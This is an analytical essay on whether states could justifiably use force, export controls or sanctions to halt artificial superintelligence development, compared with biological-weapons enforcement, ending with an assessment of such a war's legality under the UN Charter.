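Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. One discovery of that size would more than make up for a country losing three quarters of its chips, and Norland might not learn about it until it was too late.

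Norland could attack again each time Sudria recovered, but it would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. If efficiency tripled each year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. Satellites can easily spot a cluster of 100,000 chips but would probably miss one of 400. Each new attack would also risk nuclear escalation.

A single 15-month delay might still be worth having if people used it well, but a government that has just bombed its rival is not in a good position to negotiate.

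### Chips in use and chips not yet made

Most of the chips in a growing AI programme are new, so the supply of future chips can matter more than the stock that Norland could destroy. If Sudria triples both its stock of chips and the efficiency of its methods every year, its effective computing power (chips multiplied by efficiency) grows ninefold a year. If ASI needs 81 times Sudria's present effective computing power, Sudria will reach that level in two years.

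| What happens to Sudria | Time to ASI | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | None |
| It loses three quarters of its chips, then resumes tripling its stock | 2.6 years | About 8 months |
| It keeps its chips but gets no new ones | 4 years | 2 years |
| It loses three quarters of its chips and gets no new ones | 5.3 years | About 3 years and 3 months |

With these figures, cutting off the chip supply would delay Sudria about three times as long as the bombing would. The growth rates are only illustrative, but the faster the stock of chips would otherwise have grown and the further away ASI is, the greater the advantage of a cut-off. If ASI were only a few months away, new chips would hardly matter, and destroying the existing ones would gain more time.

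The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. China has an emerging chip industry and already makes some notable AI chips, but another country would find it very hard to copy the whole chain in secret.

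Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to make ASI. They assume a monitored dismantling by agreement, so the figure does not show what a war would achieve. It does suggest that chip factories would take far longer to replace than any data centre.

That loss would harm everyone, however. Some of the same manufacturing processes are used to make smartphone chips, and Norland's own economy and armed forces depend on advanced chips. The most important companies are in countries that may have no part in the race. If Norland attacked their factories to hold Sudria back, it could be making war on people who had not refused a halt and were not building ASI.

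### Export controls and sanctions

Norland may be able to cut off much of Sudria's chip supply without attacking anyone. If the chip companies are in Norland or in friendly countries, those governments can block sales to Sudria. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

The two-year delay in the example assumed a complete cut-off, which is unrealistic. Smugglers would bring in some chips, Sudria would make others, and its companies would rent computing power abroad. If Sudria still doubled its stock each year instead of tripling it, it would reach ASI in about two years and five months. The controls would have delayed it by five months, compared with eight months for bombing.

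American export controls on China provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Scher and colleagues put China's lag at about six months in 2025. Even if the controls explain all of that lag, they have not gained much time, unless China would otherwise have taken the lead. DeepSeek's efficient methods show that Chinese developers can make good progress with less computing power. However, the United States has been trying to keep its lead while still selling many chips, not to stop China altogether. A coalition that wanted a halt could impose much tighter controls.

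Broader sanctions, such as those on trade or banking, would probably work more slowly. They would hurt Sudria's whole economy, but its government would decide where to cut spending, and if it considered ASI decisive, it would presumably cut AI last. Sanctions did not prevent North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They might affect private companies more than a state programme, because companies need investors and customers.

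Non-military measures have a further advantage in a negotiation. Norland can start them early, tighten them gradually and offer to lift them once Sudria accepts inspectors, whereas it cannot undo an air raid. But these measures take time, and they give Sudria a reason to develop its own chip industry. They may also come too late if Sudria already has most of the chips it needs. An advocate of force could reasonably reserve it for that case, but Norland would then have to find and destroy nearly all of a large stock of chips.

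By contrast, an attack combined with an embargo could work well against Velay. The island would lose almost everything in a single attack and could not rebuild under the embargo.

### Copied models and surviving researchers

Norland would have the best chance of stopping a system during training, while it exists in one place and needs thousands of chips. After training, the system is a file that would fit on a portable disk, since the largest models consist of around a trillion numbers, which could be stored at one byte each. Sudria could keep copies in a dozen cities, and running one takes far fewer chips than training it did. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide "information, not a warning". An attack by Norland at that point would also come too late. Customers in Bahrain saved their data by copying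 it somewhere else, and a government that expected an attack would surely copy its most valuable model too.

Many capable models can no longer be recalled. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 above their proposed limit by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could stop people from using these models, but they hope to prevent large improvements. They would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations, a tenth of the main limit. Sixteen H100s could do that much in about 73 days, so even the small clusters that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored could reach that limit. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by spending more computing on each answer, which requires no new training.

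If an existing model could already do most of the work of AI research, destroying data centres would help even less. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then need to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them, and that such controls would be more invasive. They want a halt before anyone trains such a model.

The researchers would also survive an attack on buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main research conferences. Under an agreement, governments could stay in touch with the most important researchers, check what they were working on, and protect those who reported violations. Norland could do little of this inside a country it had just attacked. It might persuade a few researchers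 to leave, but many others would feel their country needed them more than ever.

### Knowing when the programme has stopped

Norland would also need a way to decide whether it had succeeded, and nobody can prove that a rival is hiding nothing. Arms-control negotiators know this difficulty well, and Daley takes his title from it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

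Daley expects trouble even under an agreement in which the United States and China both accept some monitoring of large training runs. Close inspection exposes secrets, so the host restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions increase doubt, which politicians in the inspecting country use to demand closer inspections. He proposes equipment that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a site is obeying the rules, and joint tests before negotiations begin, but he thinks these would only slow the cycle.

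An imposed halt would start with far more doubt than that. Like Iran, Sudria would have good reason to keep inspectors away from its surviving sites, and Norland would then suspect it of hiding chips. During the test-ban debate, opponents argued that no ban could be verified because a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern, which was possible but very difficult. Officials in Norland who wanted to continue the bombing could similarly argue that Sudria might have a hidden cluster, and Sudria would have no way to prove them wrong.

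## Why biological weapons are a different case

A biological weapons programme can manage with equipment that a vaccine factory also uses, whereas a secret data centre of any useful size needs many chips and the electricity to run them. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts to control biological weapons even considered restrictions on breweries. If Norland wanted to end Sudria's biological weapons work by force, it would have much less to look for than it would with AI.

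The law is different too, because all the great powers have already joined the BWC.

### What a halt would add to the BWC

The BWC came into force in 1975 and has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as well as weapons designed to deliver them. Other articles require members to destroy any stocks and forbid them to help anyone else acquire such weapons.

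Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. A member may keep a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine, but not to arm a missile. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement on AI mostly avoids this difficulty because it forbids training runs above a set size, whatever their purpose. An inspector could find strong evidence of a breach by counting chips, whereas counting the tanks in a vaccine factory would not show what the owner meant to do with them.

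The BWC has no such inspectors. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) calls the treaty "a gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings". Members only exchange annual declarations about their biological activities, and many don't send one.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or, under Article VI, complain to the UN Security Council. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia became the first country to use Article VI in October 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members of the Council abstained.

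A halt would therefore need inspectors and rules that stop any one great power from blocking a response to cheating. It might also need to limit some research that the BWC allows. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped them design complete genomes for new viruses, 16 of which infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. Such viruses might become useful medicines, but someone might later apply similar methods to viruses that infect people. Restricting this research might deprive patients of those medicines, so supporters of a halt would have to persuade doctors as well as diplomats.

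Attacking Sudria over biological weapons sounds easier to defend than imposing a halt on AI, because Sudria is party to a treaty that bans them. But Sudria has never agreed to admit inspectors or to accept an attack as the penalty for cheating. Norland could cite the treaty, but it would lack the evidence and authority that a proper enforcement system would provide.

### Why the BWC still has no inspectors

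Between 1995 and 2001 diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have given the BWC an inspection body. Members would have declared their most relevant facilities, received visits, and faced an investigation if another member accused them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, and that visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

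The first objection still has support. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible, since the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) agrees that compliance is hard to verify but thinks governments can still do a lot to build trust that countries are complying, for example by improving declarations and strengthening the secretariat.

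Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. After its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's last session was due on 7–11 December, before a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

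Even an agreement in December would not provide inspectors. The draft would set up another group to discuss verification, and delegates still disagreed about whether any arrangements could be legally binding. They were just as divided over export controls. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to a weapon.

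In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought the speech mattered mainly as a political signal from a country that had long resisted verification, because no expert expected AI alone to solve the verification problem. By December 2025, Fluegel had seen no further action.

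Little seems to have happened since. CBW Events' daily reports on the August 2026 session describe no American verification system, though they record that American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The White House may also lack the staff to develop such a system. Its biosecurity team had about 30 people at the end of Joe Biden's presidency but has since shrunk to a small group that includes a part-time RAND employee, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*.

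AI could still help by searching public records for signs of secret work. But DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that cheats could use the same technology to hide such signs, and that a government could use fabricated evidence to accuse a rival and justify military escalation. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants such signs to trigger an attack.

The slow progress does not mean the BWC has failed. CBW Events notes that biological weapons spread less over the past half-century than many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. But one of the countries that had led the negotiations committed the worst violation.

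### What bombing missed in Iraq and spies missed in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the BWC. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that presented itself as a civilian drug organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments only began to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

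American and British satellites could count Soviet missile silos but did not reveal what scientists in the institutes were doing. Even with better intelligence, an attack would hardly have been sensible, because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons. Washington and London privately pressed Moscow and obtained visits to some sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive biological weapons programme.

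Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own. He changed his mind when he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. This is one defector's account, but it suggests that some of those who ran the Soviet programme thought they were keeping up with a rival. Visits can correct this belief, but preparations for war would probably strengthen it.

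Iraq was a much weaker target, and the United States and its allies controlled the sky above it in 1991. They bombed the biological sites they knew about, but not al-Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, which they didn't know about. They also attacked bunkers they thought might hold biological weapons. Iraq later told inspectors that it had kept its filled bombs and warheads elsewhere, some in a railway tunnel and in pits beside a canal.

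UN inspectors first visited al-Hakam in 1991. Iraq claimed that the plant made animal feed. The inspectors kept returning, traced Iraq's imports through its foreign suppliers and found that it had bought far more material than its hospitals and laboratories could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month, it also admitted that it had put them into weapons. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of al-Hakam.

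The inspectors needed four years, even though they had extraordinary powers and could walk around the building. They had this access only because Iraq had lost a war, and Norland could not count on defeating Sudria as completely.

### False alarms in Sudan and Iraq

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed al-Shifa, a medicine factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa thirteen days earlier. The United States said that the factory was linked to al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, and that a soil sample from nearby contained an ingredient of nerve gas.

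The accusation against al-Shifa was about a chemical weapon, although Lewis treats it as a case of suspected biological weapons. The same kind of evidence would be even weaker for a biological weapon, because the ingredient that the Americans reported has few other uses, while anthrax bacteria occur naturally in soil. The United States never produced convincing proof and opposed a UN investigation that Sudan had asked for. The raid killed one man directly and destroyed an important source of medicines in a poor country, and nobody knows how many people died for lack of them.

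The mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had much larger consequences. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed he had worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories. German officials would not let American intelligence officers question him directly. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, nevertheless presented the laboratories to the Security Council in February 2003 as a fact confirmed by eyewitnesses.

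A few days later, UN inspectors visited the site Curveball had described. They found no trace of biological weapons work, and a wall blocked the route he said the trucks had used. The invasion began the following month. American troops found two suspicious trailers, which the CIA at first identified as mobile biological weapons plants. American investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. In 2011 Curveball admitted he had made up his story.

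Iraq's earlier success in hiding its programme helps to explain this failure. Analysts who had missed al-Hakam did not want to miss anything again, so they took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. An intelligence service can miss fewer weapons sites by becoming more suspicious, but it will then accuse more innocent people.

### Small sites and ambiguous research

In the late 1990s the Pentagon secretly built a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out whether an enemy could build one without attracting attention. The factory made only harmless bacteria. At about the same time, the CIA built copies of a Soviet biological bomb to study how well it worked. American officials considered both projects defensive, and they may well have been right. But a foreign intelligence service that discovered them would probably have concluded that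 they were offensive.

In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at more than 300 medical laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that he offered no documentary evidence. If suspicion were enough to justify an attack, Russia could claim the right to attack hundreds of laboratories.

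NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* observes that the use of a biological tool shows almost nothing about the user's intent. Anthropic faced this problem when it investigated possible misuse of its model, Claude. Its staff considered technical signs, such as work on germs with pandemic potential, and social ones, such as attempts to hide a user's identity. In one case, Claude still supplied information that might have helped a weapons project, because the research was explicitly about making a germ weaker. A general choosing targets might have only a satellite photograph of a building to judge by, whereas Anthropic could read the user's messages.

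Suppose Sudria spreads its programme over five ordinary laboratories, and Norland has a 70 percent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, Norland has only a 17 percent chance of finding all five (0.7⁵). Destroying four of them might achieve very little, because scientists can grow more of an organism from a small sample. If Sudria instead lost four of five data centres, it would lose much of its computing power, and buying more chips would take time.

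An attack on a laboratory could also start an outbreak. A fire might kill most of the germs, but an attacker who doesn't know what is inside cannot rely on that. The deaths in Sverdlovsk followed a small accidental release of anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person. A contagious disease might cross the border into Norland. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the World Health Organization advised Ukraine's public health laboratories to destroy dangerous germs in case the fighting released them. Most countries need laboratories of this kind.

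At the August 2026 Biological Weapons Convention talks, Iran submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Iran has a clear interest in the subject after two years of bombing. Such a ban would protect hospitals and vaccine makers, but governments would have to agree on which facilities were peaceful.

### How much AI lowers the skill needed

Most people who might want to start an epidemic don't have the skill. AI could change this, but so far the evidence comes mostly from tests on a computer. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate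 on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Laboratory work is different, because people have to use their hands and notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with this work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus. Everyone worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory and could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

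| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The AI models therefore gave no significant advantage. But with only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The AI users tended to get further before they failed, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though they could not rule out no effect or slight harm.

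The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now out of date. RAND and SecureBio, an American non-profit, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans conclude in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect, though novices might still fail because correct instructions do not give them hands-on skill.

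Biologists disagree about how much inexperience would hinder someone trying to make a biological weapon. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from years of practice under a mentor and that AI can do little to replace it, at least for now. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. Both could be right, since a weapon that kills a few people may be much easier to make than one that kills millions. The trial does not settle the question, because it tested people working alone, while a real group might pool its skills and hire someone with training.

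State programmes can already employ trained biologists, so AI that helps novices matters less to them. AI may still help their experts design more dangerous weapons. But if AI lets many more people do what only experts can do today, most of the new danger will come from people who do not work for any government.

### Groups and individuals

People who want to kill on a large scale rarely have the expertise and resources to do it with a disease, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s. It tried to make biological weapons, failed to kill anyone with them, and used nerve gas on the Tokyo subway instead. A similar group with reliable advice from an AI might succeed.

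War between states is a poor way to deal with such people. Norland could threaten Sudria's government, which has cities and an army to lose, but a cult may not care about retaliation. The cult might also be based in Norland. After someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, killing five people, some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the American army's biodefence laboratory, though a later review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. A government that is ready for war and under pressure to respond quickly could attack the wrong country long before investigators reach a conclusion.

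The earlier test for war shows how much this matters. In that example, fighting Sudria was worthwhile only if the chance of success multiplied by the chance of catastrophe came to more than 0.06. Suppose that Sudria's programme accounts for 40 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe, with the rest coming from other states, groups and individuals. If Norland has a 17 percent chance of finding and destroying all five laboratories, the war passes the test only when

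0.17 × 0.4 × c > 0.06,

where c is the chance of a biological catastrophe without a halt. Norland would have to put c at almost 0.9. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger that the attack itself releases something. But even a perfect attack on Sudria would leave 60 percent of the risk in place.

Civilian measures against biological weapons are useful mainly for stopping individuals and small groups that a war would miss. The United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, and Britain has set up a laboratory to study how to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have jointly called for laws against such uses. None of these measures would stop a determined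 state that makes its own DNA.

### Whether one war plan could serve both technologies

| | Advanced AI | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The largest data centres are easy to find | A programme can fit in ordinary laboratories |
| Existing law | No treaty limits how capable a system may be | The BWC bans the weapons but has no inspectors |
| Motive to race | Profit, and perhaps lasting dominance | Mostly fear that a rival is cheating |
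| Effect of a strike | Destroys chips that are slow to replace, though copied models survive | Destroys buildings but perhaps not the samples, and may start an outbreak |

The difference in motive is the most encouraging one for diplomacy. Lewis argues that biological weapons are unpredictable, hard to deploy and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy. His claim that almost nobody has used one is too strong, since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, but he is right that a state gains little by developing one first. Other states could also try to deter it from using the weapon, so the argument for attacking before an ASI exists does not apply to biological weapons.

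A joint plan would also weaken Norland's threats, because Sudria would find it harder to escape them by complying. If Sudria handed over its chips and opened its data centres, Norland would have some reason to believe that large-scale training had stopped. But Sudria could not show that its thousands of laboratories contained no biological weapons project. Iraq had no biological weapons programme left in 2003 and still could not satisfy the governments that invaded it. If Norland demanded proof on both AI and biological weapons before withdrawing its threat, Sudria might see no point in giving up its chips.

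Preparing for war over AI could encourage work on biological weapons. NTI argues that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others, so if China is locked out of advanced AI, it might also start to suspect American biological research. Sudria could react the same way to threats against its data centres. It might then expand its biodefence work, which Norland's analysts could easily mistake for a weapons programme.

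A halt on advanced AI would also leave some of the biological danger from AI in place. Hindustan Times reports that a fairly small model with the right biological data can design new viruses that attack bacteria. Some such models might fall below a limit meant for much larger systems. Governments would have to regulate them separately, whatever they decided about war.

Force against a biological programme could still make sense in rare cases. Suppose a defector brings proof that Estmark, which has no nuclear weapons, is about to use a biological weapon kept at a single remote site. Norland might reasonably want a plan for seizing or isolating that site without releasing the biological agent. Such a plan would require disease specialists, protective equipment and vaccines, and would be almost useless against Sudria's data centres.

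## Whether such a war would be lawful and just

A raid to seize a biological weapon that Estmark was about to use would probably be lawful, because many international lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. Bombing a data centre would be much harder to justify legally, and lawyers have only begun to discuss it. In an October 2026 blog post, *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, Future of Citizenship asked how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) responded to warnings from the heads of AI companies by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. No special rules on force and AI exist yet, but the general rules on force apply.

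### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The two main exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence.

The UN Security Council can use force before anyone has attacked. Article 42 of the UN Charter allows it to use air, sea or land forces once it has found a threat to the peace and considers measures such as sanctions inadequate. The Council could declare that building artificial superintelligence (ASI) anywhere threatens the peace, and its decision would bind every UN member, including those that had refused a halt. But the decision would need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) could veto it.

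A state does not need the Security Council's approval to defend itself. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which some lawyers take to mean that the attack must have begun. Others think the Charter kept an older right to act just before an attack. They usually trace the limits of that right to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that bombed a training run because the resulting AI might be dangerous in two years would have had plenty of time to deliberate, so it would not meet Webster's test.

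After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States claimed a wider right to act against threats that were still forming. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes such doctrines of preventive self-defence as legally contested. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general rejected the wider claim in 2004. It thought a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take that evidence to the Security Council.

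Some lawyers would instead let a state use force at its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if an attack is not imminent. This reading suits ASI best, because bombing a data centre achieves little once someone has trained the system and copied it. But it applies only if the enemy intends to attack, and Sudria may intend only to sell software.

### Whether self-defence covers ASI

Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bases early action against ASI on Article 51. This raises a problem besides timing, because Article 51 concerns self-defense against an armed attack. An ASI that escaped from Sudria might kill everyone in Norland, but Sudria would not have attacked Norland. When the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive fallout across Europe in 1986, no government treated the disaster as an armed attack.

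Norland's claim would be stronger if Sudria planned to conquer its rivals with ASI, but the best-known precedent would still count against it. Israel defended its 1981 raid on Osirak as self-defence against a future nuclear attack, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter.

Scher and colleagues also cite the Security Council's powers as a precedent, but those powers belong to the Council as a whole, whereas Article XII lets one member decide alone. Their other examples, such as the bombing of Iran, show that states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but not that other states accept such attacks as lawful, which a precedent in international law requires.

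Sabotage by computer is easier to justify. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at the American military academy at West Point, argues that most cyber operations, even disruptive ones, would probably not count as a use of force. A state that corrupted the data used to train a rival's model might therefore not need to claim self-defence, but it would still have to respect other limits on what states may do to each other. Some sabotage is destructive enough to count as force. Many lawyers put Stuxnet in that category, although no state has officially done so.

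A supporter could also appeal to necessity, a legal excuse for breaking a rule when that is the only way to escape a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. No government protested, although the ship flew the Liberian flag. This is a rare example of a state bombing something because of an accident, and many people picture the danger from ASI as an accident. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck, and necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state. Necessity might excuse Norland for breaking a trade agreement to withhold chips from Sudria.

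### Enforcement against a party

Estmark signed the agreement, so Norland can argue that Estmark consented to the attack in advance. Such consent has precedents, such as the African Union's founding treaty, which allows the union to intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. But the union's assembly must first approve the intervention, whereas the draft agreement allows Norland to attack on its own authority.

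Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. *Above Every Treaty* gives the example of a treaty between two countries to trade in slaves. It also reports that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, included the ban on aggression in its 2022 list of such norms.

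Members of the draft agreement would promise not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression, but lawyers disagree about whether force is aggression when the target agreed to it years earlier. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, so perhaps it may also consent in advance. But a government that fights those troops when they arrive has presumably withdrawn its consent. Supporters could avoid much of this dispute by requiring a Security Council vote before any attack, though this would delay action.

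The draft agreement also tries to bind states that leave. Under Article XV, a state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still be attacked if credible evidence shows that it is working towards ASI. Scher and colleagues cite the UN's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had already withdrawn from the NPT. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea, and it did not authorise an attack.

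### Enforcement against an outsider

Velay never signed the treaty, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without that state's consent. Article I in the online version of *If Anyone Builds It*'s draft treaty obliges members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against ASI development in non-member countries. Velay would still have its right not to be bombed, although the clause can stop one member from obstructing another.

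States also have no general duty to stay weak. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in 1986 that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. Velay's data centres might not even count as armaments.

Norland might argue that the threat comes from companies on the island, and that Velay is unwilling or unable to stop them. Several governments have used this argument to justify attacking armed groups in other countries. The argument is contested even in those cases, and the companies on Velay are not attacking anyone.

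The Security Council is a much better route, and in this case it might work. The coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would include every permanent member except France. If France and enough other members agreed, the Council could order Velay to close the data centres and authorise force if it refused. If the great powers genuinely support a halt, they have less need for Article XII's claim about self-defence.

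### An imposed halt

Sudria can veto a Security Council resolution if it is a permanent member, as China is. It has not consented to being attacked, and it is not about to attack anyone. Norland would therefore have no legal basis for the war under any widely accepted reading of the UN Charter. The General Assembly could recommend action if the Council were deadlocked, but most lawyers doubt that this would make an otherwise unlawful war lawful.

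An unlawful attack would also give Sudria the right to defend itself, and other states could lawfully help defend it. A state has no right of self-defence against an operation that the Security Council has authorised.

If Sudria signs a treaty without a fight because Norland threatened war, Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes the treaty void if the threat violated the Charter. The next government in Sudria could then correctly say that the halt had never bound it. This is a serious problem for any state that prepares for war to get an agreement. Norland could reduce the problem by offering real concessions, so that Sudria had its own reasons to sign and comply, but the threat would still leave the treaty's validity in doubt.

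The war's legality matters even though powerful states often ignore the law. The Center for International Policy argues that the United States has stopped even trying to work within a legal framework, and cites the January 2026 raid on Caracas, in which American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. But a halt depends on governments keeping their promises to one another for decades, and Norland would have trouble persuading Sudria to rely on a treaty if it had just broken the Charter.

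### Whether announced preparation is an unlawful threat

The Charter also forbids threats of force, so Norland's preparations might be illegal even before any fighting starts. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits a state to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. The court declined to judge the policy of nuclear deterrence, but it gave a test for threats of any kind. A state's declared readiness to use force is lawful if using that force would be lawful, and is an illegal threat otherwise. The court added that a state may not threaten force to make another follow a particular political or economic path.

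By this test, it is lawful to warn Velay that the Security Council's members will enforce a resolution, but unlawful to tell Sudria to close its data centres by March or lose them. Suriname issued a similar ultimatum in 2000, when its patrol boat crews ordered an oil rig working for Guyana to leave a disputed area within 12 hours or face the consequences. Nobody fired, but in 2007 an arbitration tribunal found that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force.

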